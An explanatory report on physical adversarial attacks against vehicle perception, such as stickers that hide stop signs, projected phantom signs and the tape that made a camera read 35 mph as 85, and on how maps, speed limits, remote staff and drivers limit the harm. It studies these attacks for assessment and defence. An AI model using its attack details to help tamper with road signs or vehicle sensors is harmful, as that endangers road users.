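# How maps, operating limits, remote staff and supervising drivers contain perception attacks on vehicles

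## Perception attacks and the safeguards around them

A perception attack is a physical change to a road scene, such as a sticker, poster or projected image, that makes a vehicle's sensing software report something false. The vehicle may miss a real stop sign or brake for one that does not exist. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on traffic-sign software since at least 2017, mostly by measuring how often the software misreads an altered sign. People on the road, however, care about what the vehicle does next, which depends not only on its cameras but also on whether it has a map of the road, where and how fast it may drive, whether remote staff can help it, and whether a driver is supervising it.

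### From camera image to movement

A conventional driving system turns images into movement in stages. The camera captures a series of still frames. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures, locates and names the objects in each frame, such as stop signs, pedestrians and cars. A tracker links detections across frames, so that the system does not lose a sign when the detector briefly misses it. A planner uses the tracked objects, the lane and the traffic rules to choose a path and a speed. A controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

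A perception attack causes an error in the detector, and the later stages may then work exactly as designed on a false input. A planner that receives a false stop sign, for example, plans a stop. But the error can also disappear before it affects how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, took published attacks that hide stop signs and measured on a real road how often each one defeated its detector at each distance. They then fed those failure rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The best attack defeated its detector about 70% of the time, yet the car stopped at the line in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks were weak at longer range, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. But when the same researchers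 designed an attack to work against the whole chain, violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

Some newer systems are not divided into such clear stages. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts the staged design with driving models that use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to interpret the scene and choose a manoeuvre. Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, combines the two approaches. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects for later stages, while a vision-language model handles scenes that need more interpretation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the vision-language component to the way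 Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their own systems. Where the stages merge, there may be no separate "stop sign" output to inspect, so an assessor has to judge the system by what the vehicle does.

### Hiding attacks and appearing attacks

*Seeing isn't Believing*, a 2018 paper on fooling object detectors, already used the two names that researchers use for these attacks today. One is the hiding attack, which stops the vehicle from detecting something real. For example, if a printed patch on a stop sign hides it from the detector, a car that relies on the detector alone will drive on, even though a person walking past can still see the sign.

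An appearing attack makes the vehicle detect something that is not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They call such an image a phantom, meaning a picture without depth, from a projector or a screen, that a vehicle treats as a real object. The same error occurs on ordinary streets without an attacker. Waymo's *Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) describes a stop sign reflected in a San Francisco shop window, which the cameras pick up and the lidar helps rule out.

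Hiding and appearing attacks put different people in danger. A hiding attack makes the vehicle fail to act, which endangers whoever is crossing in front of it, while an appearing attack makes it act without cause, and the risk then comes largely from the traffic behind. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a sensible rule against a hidden sign, but stopping for a phantom on a fast road creates the danger.

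Tests on production cars have given very uneven results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that attacks meant to hide signs had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, got false signs to appear on the displays of cars from two brands in 97% of runs.

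### Who is driving

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Sorting these levels into three groups is enough for judging a perception attack.

In the lowest group, Level 0, the system only warns or informs the driver. For example, a camera reads a speed-limit sign and the dashboard shows the number, while the person does all the driving. SAE International excludes warning systems from its definition of driving automation because they do none of the driving and do not change the driver's job. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, because it steps in only for a moment. But a false detection by that system can still make a car brake, even at Level 0.

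The system continuously controls either steering or speed at Level 1, and both at Level 2. The person in the driver's seat is a supervising driver, who must watch the road, correct the system's mistakes and do the rest of the driving. The term "driver-assistance system" commonly covers these systems and those that only give warnings.

Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving while engaged, with no human supervising from the seat. At Level 4 the system must also handle its own failures within stated limits, and Level 5 would remove those limits. At Level 3 a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system requests it. That request depends on the software detecting a problem, so if it has mistaken a phantom for a real sign, no request goes out.

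SAE International assigns the level to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 0 on a side street and at Level 2 on the motorway minutes later. The level describes the role that the design gives a person, so a driver who has stopped watching still has the role of driver. A manufacturer who answers a disclosure with "this is a Level 2 system" is saying that the driver is supposed to catch the misreading, but gives no evidence that anyone will.

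A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a person or system brings a vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver must bring the vehicle to this state, and at Level 3 the person on call must. At Levels 4 and 5 the system does it alone, which can mean anything from stopping in its lane to pulling off the road. This protects against faults that the vehicle detects, but a false sign that passes every check does not trigger the stop.

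### The four safeguards

A high-definition map is a stored, lane-level record of a road, including its signs and signals, that the vehicle compares with what it senses. Before its cars begin operating in a new area, Waymo records lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks by having staff drive sensor-carrying vehicles down each street (Waymo, 2020). The map can then supply information that the car's cameras cannot capture, such as a stop sign facing traffic on the cross street. If an attack hides a sign, the map can supply it. The map is weaker evidence against an attack that makes a false sign appear, because a sign missing from the map may be real but newly installed. The map also does not record pedestrians, so it cannot reveal that one has been hidden or faked.

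A driving system's operating limits, known as its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it. A geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the system will not drive, can enforce some of these limits. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Limits can keep a vehicle off a road where an attacker's poster hangs, and they can reduce its speed when it encounters one. In a 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues put the minimum braking distance at about 15 metres from 30 mph and at 45 metres for speeds above 50 mph. An automated driving system permits its own use only inside its domain, but at Levels 1 and 2, SAE International makes the driver responsible for judging whether a place is suitable for switching the feature on.

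Remote assistance means off-site staff answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path while the vehicle keeps control. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane; a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. Remote driving means an off-site person steers, brakes or accelerates directly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's practice as remote assistance. Its staff respond to specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That ratio can work only if most cars don't need to ask for help most of the time. It also means that a car that misreads a sign and doesn't ask for help gets none.

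Of the four safeguards, manufacturers of driver-assistance cars most readily mention the supervising driver, the only one who looks at the road with human eyes. A patch that defeats a detector usually leaves the sign legible to a person, but the driver may not be paying attention. SAE International names over-reliance through complacency as a reason for a car to monitor its user, and a driver who notices the error still needs time to correct the car.

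Which of these a vehicle has depends mostly on its type. Individual models depart from the pattern below.

| Type of system | Stored map | Operating limits | Remote assistance | Supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only (Level 0) | Rarely lane-level | None in the SAE sense | No | Driver does all the driving |
| Steers, controls speed, or both (Levels 1–2) | On some models | Yes, but the driver may have to observe them | No | Yes |
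| Automated, with a person on call (Level 3) | Usually | Yes, software enforces them | Not normally | No, but a person must take over on request |
| Driverless taxi or shuttle (Level 4) | Usually | Yes, often with a geofence | Usually | No |

The driver-assistance car therefore leans hardest on one person's attention, while the driverless taxi has to make do without it.

### Assessing a disclosed attack

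When a research team discloses a new attack, anyone judging it has to ask what would stop a particular vehicle's misreading from causing harm, and how sure they can be of the answer.

Saying that a safeguard "stops" an attack can mean that it prevents the wrong action, reduces the severity of the outcome, or helps the vehicle recover. If a billboard flashes a stop sign, a map that shows no stop sign at that spot may prevent the car from braking at all. A low operating speed does not prevent the false stop, but it reduces the severity of a rear-end collision. A driver who presses the accelerator after a second of hard braking helps the car recover by shortening the episode. A company that has evidence of recovery has not shown prevention, though a press statement can easily blur the two.

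An assessment can go through the following steps in order.

1. Establish what the researchers measured: errors in single camera frames, a false sign on a dashboard, or a change in how the whole vehicle moved.
2. Identify the feature that was in use, its level, and the person, if any, who had the job of watching.
3. Decide whether the attack hides something or makes something appear, and name the wrong action that would follow and who would be in its way.
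4. Check whether a stored map covers the object in question, and what the software does when map and camera disagree.
5. Check whether the vehicle's operating limits allow it on that road, at that hour and at that speed.
6. Check whether the misreading would lead the vehicle to contact remote staff, and whether an answer could arrive before the harm.
7. Where there is a supervising driver, compare the time available with the time a real driver needs to notice and correct the car.
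8. For each safeguard that survives these checks, state whether it prevents, reduces or speeds recovery, and what evidence supports that.

The first step eliminates many attacks, since an attack that never gets past the detector needs no safeguard. It is also the least understood step. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of the field, found a lack of research into why some attacks on a detector do not cause the vehicle to fail. Without that explanation, a harmless result on one car is weak evidence that the attack will be harmless on the next model, or on the same car after a software update.

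An assessor cannot simply count safeguards, because some of them fail together. Maps do not show pedestrians, so they cannot expose a false one. The software may then not contact remote staff, and a vehicle with both safeguards can end up protected by neither. A speed cap, by contrast, works whether or not anything on board has detected the error.

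## Tracing a misreading to what the vehicle does

A detector can miss a stop sign that the dashboard still shows, and a false sign can appear on the dashboard without changing how the car drives. To judge whether such an error endangers anyone, an assessor has to trace its effects through the rest of the vehicle, and few research teams have done this.

### What a 70% success rate can contain

In the 2023 simulation study, patched stop signs never made the car cross the line. To get the detector figures behind that result, Wang and colleagues filmed each patched sign with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 and divided the approach into nine distance bands. In each band, they counted how often the detector found the sign over at least 400 video frames. An attack's success rate is the average share of misses across the nine bands. The highest, 71.2%, came from a 2018 sticker attack called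 RP2 against an older detector, YOLO v2.

YOLO v2, however, detects signs poorly at long range. Beyond 20 metres it never detected the unaltered sign, so five of the nine distance bands counted as near-total successes for the patch even though the detector missed the sign without it. The clean sign's average miss rate, calculated in the same way, is about 66%. The patch therefore added roughly five percentage points, all within 10 metres of the sign. Between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

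The SIB attack, from *Seeing isn't Believing*, beat the detector YOLO v3 in 53% of frames on average. But at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking, YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to pick it up in time. An attack's success rate just outside the braking distance is therefore much more informative than its average over the whole approach.

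The simulation may still have understated the attack's effect on the car. Wang and colleagues randomly deleted some of the simulator's correct detections, at the rates they had measured on the road, rather than rendering the patches. Random deletion leaves scattered detections that a tracker can use, whereas a real patch might make a detector miss the object for many frames in a row.

The researchers traced the attacks' weakness to two design faults. The attackers had tuned their patterns on sign sizes that do not match those a camera sees as a car approaches, and they had ignored braking distance and the rest of the driving system. Correcting both faults produced the rise of around 70 points in violations, so the car had resisted the earlier attacks partly because they were poorly designed.

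### Three published attacks on four production cars

Manufacturers do not publish their detectors, so a simulation built from public software cannot show how a car on sale would respond. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 for the production-car study they presented in February 2025. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the exact models, and instead published five candidates, one of them a decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the four cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

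The researchers chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and a 2022 method called FTE, that had already worked on detectors other than the ones their inventors had tuned them on. FTE had also fooled one unidentified production car. Because an attacker normally has no access to a manufacturer's software, the researchers tuned each sticker pattern against a public detector and then tried it on the cars, a method known as a black-box transfer attack. Two public detectors (YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN), three attacks and five functions gave 30 combinations, and they ran each combination three times.

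The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. In each run the car approached the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed-limit sign.

Every run failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. Both exceptions were on C2's stop-sign function, where RP2 tuned on Faster R-CNN and SIB tuned on YOLO v5 each hid the sign in all three runs. No patch affected C2's speed-limit function, and FTE failed on every car.

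The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested mostly academic detectors. None of the attacks had publicly released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Poor copies do not explain the gap, because on public detectors the rebuilt attacks came close to the published rates or beat them. A low published rate also doesn't mean that a particular car is safe. The RP2 paper reported that the attack transferred to other detectors less than 20% of the time, but one version worked every time on C2.

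The sample is small, and it is safer to say that the results cover four cars than to use Wang and colleagues' estimate that they cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including the brand whose car they did not test, and assumes that one model represents a brand's whole range. Three runs per combination are also too few to expose an unreliable attack, since one that works one time in ten will fail three times in a row about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the light would have changed completely.

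These runs all show whether a driver would have seen the sign on the dashboard display, but the researchers did not measure whether any car braked or failed to brake.

### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept a stop sign on its display until the car had passed the sign, regardless of what the camera saw. In this behavior, which they call spatial memorization, the software stores a detected sign with its location and clears it only after the car has gone by.

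To test whether the software stored signs, the researchers parked a car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the empty spot. If the software had stored a stop sign, the symbol would disappear from the display as the car passed the spot. A stored speed limit would appear on the display at the same point.

C2, C3 and C4 still retained the sign after 60 seconds, even when they had detected it for only one second. C1 did not retain it in any run. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds, so it cannot explain why the other three cars retained the sign. A stored map can also hold signs that the car's own cameras have never captured.

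A vehicle that remembers the signs it detects is harder to attack by hiding a stop sign but easier to attack with a false one. One detection is enough to put a sign in memory, so an attacker hiding a real sign must defeat the detector throughout the approach, while an attacker using a false sign has to fool it only once.

### Two formulas for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas, which estimate a whole approach from the frame counts that researchers already collect. They use five quantities:

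- d is the distance from which the detector can read the unaltered sign.
- n is the number of equal bands into which the researchers divide that distance.
- fᵢ is the share of frames in band i in which the attack succeeds.
- v is the car's speed.
- t is the shortest look that is enough to store a sign.

In time t the car covers a distance of vt. The approach therefore contains d/(vt) separate chances to store the sign, and each band contains d/(nvt) of them. That number is the exponent in both formulas:

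SysHA = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

SysHA is the system-level success rate of a hiding attack, meaning the probability that the attack succeeds at every chance. SysAA is the rate for an appearing attack, meaning the probability that it succeeds at least once. The product in its formula is the probability that the attack fails at every chance, so subtracting that from 1 gives SysAA.

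Suppose the approach has five bands with one chance in each, so the exponent is 1, and each attack succeeds in 50% of frames in every band. The hiding attack then succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, and the appearing attack in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. A researcher who reported only frame counts would describe both as 50% effective.

Averages can mislead even more when results are uneven. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one of two bands and always works in the other. Its average success rate is again 50%, but a hiding attack with these results would fail in every approach, while an appearing attack would succeed in every one.

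They then applied SysHA to the three published attacks under conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the detector's inner workings (a white-box setting). They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, because nobody outside the companies knows the true value of t.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Weakest 5-metre band | SysHA |
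|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

RP2 and FTE collapse because each leaves a stretch of road where the detector sees the sign nearly all the time. SIB leaves no such stretch and keeps about half its strength. On six detectors that the attacker had not tuned the patches on, the average across the three attacks fell from 39.1% per frame to a SysHA of 12.6%.

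The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the white-box tests, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective per frame as its appearing attack, but with memory taken into account, the appearing attack succeeded in 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1%. Based on SysAA, one would also expect the 97% that Ma and colleagues reported for false signs on car displays, although a display result does not show how the car would have responded to the sign.

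Both formulas treat the distance bands as independent. An assessor should check that assumption before using the numbers, because a patch that beats the detector at 20 metres is probably more likely than usual to beat it at 18. If success at one distance guaranteed success at all others, the 50% attack would hide the sign in 50% of approaches instead of 3.1%, and the false sign would appear in 50% instead of 96.9%. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. On the production cars, every combination worked either three times out of three or not at all, which looks more like a fixed property of the patch and the car than a series of independent trials.

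SysHA also does not account for how late the car detects a sign. It counts an attack as a failure if the car stores the sign at any point before passing it, even 6 metres from the post, although a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. RP2 is weakest at 5 to 10 metres, so some of the attacks counted as failures would still leave a car in the junction. The formula estimates whether the sign will appear on the dashboard at all, which is enough for a speed limit but can overstate the protection at a stop line.

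### Does memory explain the failed attacks?

Wang and colleagues call memorization one potential major factor behind the low success rate, noting that the 12.6% they calculated for detectors with memory is close to the 6.7% they saw on the cars. Their car-by-car results fit this explanation less well.

If memory were the main defence, C1 should have been the easy target because it does not store signs, but all six combinations failed on it. The only car that any patch fooled was C2, which does store signs. The most likely reason for the failures on C1 is that patterns tuned on public detectors did not transfer to its software. Memory could still explain why all 18 speed-limit combinations failed, since those cars store signs, but poor transfer could explain those failures too. Stored maps played no part, because the researchers had put up the signs temporarily on a roof where no map would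 show them.

The two successful attacks on C2 also look more serious given that C2 remembers signs. In the memory test, seeing a sign for one second was enough for C2 to store it, and a car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. Two patches nevertheless kept the stop sign off C2's display for the whole approach, three times each, so its detector must have missed the patched signs almost the entire time.

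The low test speed also matters, and the researchers' formula gives an estimate of how much. Suppose a patch defeats the detector at 90% of its chances, the sign is readable from 50 metres, and t is one second. At 5 mph the car has about 22 chances to store the sign, and the attack hides it in about 9% of approaches. At 30 mph the car has fewer than four chances, and the attack succeeds in about 68% of approaches. By this estimate, a slow test overstates the resistance of any car that remembers signs. Blur and vibration at road speed might weaken the patch, though, and only a test at 25 or 30 mph could show which effect is larger.

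The 28 failures are good evidence that these three attacks, built without knowledge of the cars, did not work on most of the functions tested. They are weaker evidence that the attacks would fail on the same cars at normal speed, and they do not show that memory would protect a car from an attacker who had tuned a patch on that car's detector.

### Split-second phantoms

Researchers were already testing appearing attacks on production vehicles several years earlier. In 2020 Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of its Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, a camera that owners add to an existing car. They wanted to find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still have an effect.

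*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an October 2020 magazine article reposted by the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion University, reports that a phantom image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that a tenth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye in experiments with a projector.

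In the best-known demonstration, the Tesla stopped for a sign that flashed up in an advertisement, but the sources differ on how long the sign was shown. Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds on their project page, the same exposure the article gives for the Mobileye. In their short paper on the Tesla demonstration, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, describe nine frames lasting 500 milliseconds. The longer time is safer to quote for the Tesla. That test took place on a closed campus road, with a television screen in place of the billboard. In another test, the researchers projected a pedestrian figure onto a closed road, and the Tesla braked from 18 mph to 14.

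The Mobileye 630 is a Level 0 system because it only shows signs and warnings on a small display in front of the driver and has no control over the car. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, a projected sign made it show 90. It rejected signs of the wrong shape and showed nothing for 15 of the 21 nonstandard speed limits that the researchers projected. But it accepted signs in the wrong colours, and for five of the nonstandard limits it showed a real one instead, such as 80 for a projected 88.

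Both systems made the same kind of error, but the danger differs because the driver can act before the car responds in one case and only afterwards in the other. The Mobileye displays its misreading, which leads to harm only if the driver looks at the display, believes that a city street has a limit of 90 km/h, and accelerates. Autopilot brakes first, so the driver can only correct it afterwards, and whoever is behind has to brake too. The phantom may have gone before the driver looks for it, which complicates Tesla's reply to the researchers that Autopilot is for fully attentive drivers.

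These differences depend on how the car connects sign reading to its controls, and a manufacturer can change that connection. If it feeds the speed-limit reading into cruise control, a false number that would otherwise only appear on the display makes the car accelerate by itself, with no change to the camera or detector. An assessor who reads that a phantom "only" produced a warning should therefore ask whether any other feature in the car uses that reading.

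This evidence covers one Tesla model and one add-on device, on software that is now at least six years old, so it cannot show how cars on sale in 2026 would respond. It does show that an appearing attack on a roadside screen can make a production car brake.

### Checking the camera against lidar and radar

A projected pedestrian has no body, so a sensor that measures distance should detect nothing where the camera detects a person. The Tesla in these experiments had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it braked anyway. Nassi and colleagues concluded that when the camera detected a phantom and the depth sensors did not, the car's software treated it as real. They suspect a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy, although none of their papers includes confirmation from Tesla.

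Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the driverless-taxi company Cruise, told the magazine that lidar would have defeated the attack because it measures distance regardless of the picture on a billboard. He may be right about the sensor, but the researchers did not test any vehicle with lidar, and Miller was speaking about the kind of system his employer built. The effect of a cross-check also depends on the rule the software applies when the sensors disagree, as the Tesla's radar showed.

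There are two simple rules, and each protects against a different attack. If the vehicle reacts whenever either sensor reports an object, a patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera does little harm, since lidar still detects the person, but a phantom makes the car brake. If it reacts only when both sensors agree, it ignores the phantom but also any real pedestrian that one sensor has missed. Ben Nassi, the lead researcher, acknowledged the stricter rule's drawback in the same article: "Mitigating phantoms comes with a price." Miller replied that lidar-equipped vehicles had solved the problem, but did not say how. Engineers can reduce the tradeoff by weighing each sensor's confidence, or by slowing gently while the sensors disagree, but they cannot eliminate it.

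Traffic signs are a harder case than pedestrians because the information on a sign is printed on a flat surface. Lidar can show that a "stop sign" is part of a large billboard, or a reflection in a shop window like the one Waymo's cars encountered in San Francisco. If someone puts a patch on a real stop sign, lidar can detect a panel on a post but cannot recover the missing word from distance measurements alone. Radar gives even less detail about a small panel.

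Nassi and colleagues also built GhostBusters, software that checks detected signs without an extra sensor. It passes each sign to four small neural networks, which examine its reflected light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their outputs. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real sign. Those tests used the researchers' own recordings of projected signs, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

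A printed false sign on an ordinary post would be much harder for all of these checks to catch, because it has a solid surface, reflects light as a sign should, and stands where signs normally stand. To reject it, a vehicle needs independent knowledge of which signs belong on that road.

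## Checking what the cameras report against a map

A high-definition map can supply that independent knowledge, because its makers recorded the road before the attacker arrived. For a stop sign, the map typically includes its position, the direction it faces and the lanes it governs. Road edges and other lines are stored as strings of points, accurate to centimetres. Developers have traditionally built such maps by using software to assemble sensor data and having people label the result by hand, according to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The labelling is slow and expensive, so the map is always somewhat out of date.

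### How a car finds its place on the map

Before the software can look up a sign on the map, it has to know the car's position to well within the width of a lane. GPS alone is often too imprecise, partly because buildings reflect the satellite signals. Lidar is more precise. The car compares its laser scan of the street with one stored in the map and finds the position where the two match best. Rain, fog and changes to the street since it was mapped make the match worse. An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, tracks the car's movement between readings, but its errors build up over time.

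Driverless systems usually combine all three, a method known as multi-sensor fusion. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives an accuracy of 5.4 centimetres for the version from Baidu, the Chinese company whose Apollo system drives robotaxis. With the vehicle's position fixed, the software can calculate where each mapped sign should appear in the camera image and compare that with what the detector finds.

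Waymo still works this way. The company says its cars use the map to track their location at all times (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*). It has also said that the cars take permanent road features from the map so that the onboard sensors can focus on moving objects.

### When map and camera disagree

Manufacturers rarely publish the rule their software applies when the cameras and the map conflict. One cautious rule is to stop if either shows a stop sign, and to follow the lower speed limit if the two differ. The table applies this rule to four disagreements.

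| Map | Camera | Cautious rule | If an attacker caused the difference | If the map is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | No sign | Stop | The hiding attack fails | Needless stop where a sign used to be |
| No sign | Stop sign | Stop | The appearing attack succeeds | Correct stop at a new sign |
| 35 mph | 85 mph | Drive at 35 | The attack fails | Car drives below a raised limit |
| 60 mph | 25 mph | Slow to 25 | The attack succeeds | Correct speed under a new, lower limit |

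A map protects almost completely against a patch on a stop sign that it already includes. Even if the patch fools the detector in every frame of the approach, the car will still stop, because it relies on the map for the sign. Spatial memorization works only if the detector recognizes the sign at least once.

The same rule gives no protection against a false stop sign. The car stops if either source contains a sign, so adding a map to a camera can cause extra stops but can't cancel one the camera triggers. An attacker can therefore make the car stop by fooling only the camera, but has to defeat both sources to make it miss a sign.

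Speed limits follow the same pattern. A reading that is too high has no effect because the mapped limit caps it, but one that is too low slows the car. Software can reduce this effect by easing off the accelerator instead of braking, and by dropping the low reading if later signs contradict it. When the lower limit is real, as it often is near a school or a building site, both measures can keep the car above the limit for longer.

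### Why a car cannot ignore an unmapped sign

A manufacturer could block false stop signs by letting the map overrule the camera, so that the car obeys only the signs it has on record. The trouble is that most unmapped signs the camera detects may well be real. How many depends on three quantities:

- r is the share of approaches on which there is a real stop sign missing from the map.
- d is the share of those signs that the camera detects.
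- f is the share of approaches without any sign on which the camera detects one anyway.

The probability that a detected, unmapped sign is real is then

P = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose, hypothetically, that r is 1 in 10,000, d is 99% and f is 1 in 100,000. In a million approaches there are 100 real unmapped signs, of which the camera detects 99. It also raises about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of the 109 unmapped signs it reports are real. A car that ignored all 109 would run 99 real stop signs to avoid 10 needless stops.

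An appearing attack exploits that trust. The formula includes only ordinary false alarms, but attacks are so rare that including them would barely change P. If attackers fooled one approach in a million, P would fall only from about 91% to 90%. They would have to fool about 90 in a million before an unmapped sign became more likely to be false than real. At a junction where someone has put up a false sign, every detection is wrong, but the software can't identify that junction.

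The result depends heavily on how current the map is. If mapmakers update it often enough that only 1 approach in 100,000 has a real unmapped sign, P drops to about 50%, and at 1 in a million it drops to 9%. Frequent updates therefore keep a car from missing new signs and also give the software better grounds for doubting a false one.

Even at 9%, stopping is the better choice if running a real stop sign is more than about ten times as harmful as stopping for a false one, which is plausible on a city street. On a motorway, stop signs hardly ever occur and a sudden stop is much more dangerous. Even a crude map shows the type of road, so the software can set a very low r on motorways and require more evidence before it brakes.

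### McAfee's altered speed-limit sign

In February 2020, after 18 months' work on traffic signs, researchers at the security company McAfee published the best-known case of a camera reading a speed limit too high. They first made stickers that fooled an image classifier connected to a webcam, then found that the stickers also fooled the older Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. They kept removing stickers until only one short strip of black tape was left, and the camera still read the 35 mph sign as 85.

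The reading mattered because a driver could double-tap the control lever to set cruise control to the limit the car had just read. When the researchers did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it got there. McAfee told Fortune (2020) that the problem was not a serious risk to motorists.

A stored limit of 35 mph would have kept the car at 35 under the cautious rule. A cruder check of the road type would also have rejected the 85 mph reading, since only one road in the United States, a toll road in Texas, has that limit. But that check would miss smaller errors. In McAfee's laboratory tests, some altered 35 mph signs were read as 45, which is believable on many streets, and only a stored limit for that particular road would expose the error.

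This result applies to one older generation of camera. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera at the time, which did not misread the sign, though McAfee's researchers called that testing very limited. Mobileye had told them that newer versions handled such cases, and the newest Teslas then did not seem to read signs at all.

### Speed assistance in Europe

European law has since made it common for cars to combine a camera with a map. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required intelligent speed assistance on newly approved models since July 2022 and on every new car since July 2024. When the car exceeds the speed limit, the system alerts the driver, for example with a warning or resistance in the accelerator pedal. The driver can push past the resistance to go faster, and can switch the system off.

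The regulation lets carmakers take the speed limit from road signs that the car observes, from roadside signals or electronic map data, or from both kinds of source. It does not require them to use the lower number when the sources differ. The preamble to the European Commission's 2021 technical rules gives explicit numerical signs at the roadside precedence over other information in the car. That makes sense where the map is out of date, but a car that followed it strictly would use an altered sign reading 85 instead of a correct stored limit of 35.

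A misread speed limit does little direct harm in speed assistance, because the driver still chooses the speed. If the system reads the limit too high, it fails to warn a speeding driver, and if it reads it too low, it gives an annoying alert. The risk grows when a carmaker feeds the same limit into cruise control, as Tesla had done in the cars McAfee tested. A statement that a car "combines camera and map" to meet the European rules is therefore weak evidence that the map would correct a misreading caused by a sticker on a sign. An assessor needs to know which source the car uses when the two disagree, and what the resulting limit controls.

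### Road works, stale maps and things that move

Some real stop signs never appear on a map, such as those that road workers hold up for a few minutes and those that North American school buses extend from their sides. Waymo leaves such changes to live perception, and says its onboard system recognises road closures and construction zones missing from the map and adjusts in real time. This is the right design for genuine road works, but it also means that the software must act on what its cameras report in the scenes where a false sign could most easily pass as real.

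A company can keep its map more current by collecting updates from the cars themselves. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to abuse these updates. An attacker can invent many fake vehicles that send in false positions, or can intercept and change the messages that real vehicles send. A perception attack might have a similar effect without any hacking. If a false sign fooled enough passing cars, and the mapmaker accepted their matching reports, the sign could enter the map, and later cars would find it both on camera and on the map. Requiring more reports or a human check makes this harder but leaves the map out of date for longer.

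No map lists pedestrians or other vehicles, although a stored crossing can justify slowing down. Maps cover traffic lights less fully than signs, because they store a light's position but not its current colour. Software that fails to find a mapped light can treat the junction as one with a broken signal and stop, but the check would not catch a red light misread as green.

### Attacks on the car's position

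Every map lookup depends on the car's estimate of its own position. Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that false GPS signals can corrupt that estimate even when the car also uses lidar and inertial sensors. Such spoofing weakens the map as a defense against perception attacks, although it is not itself a perception attack because it changes nothing in the visible scene.

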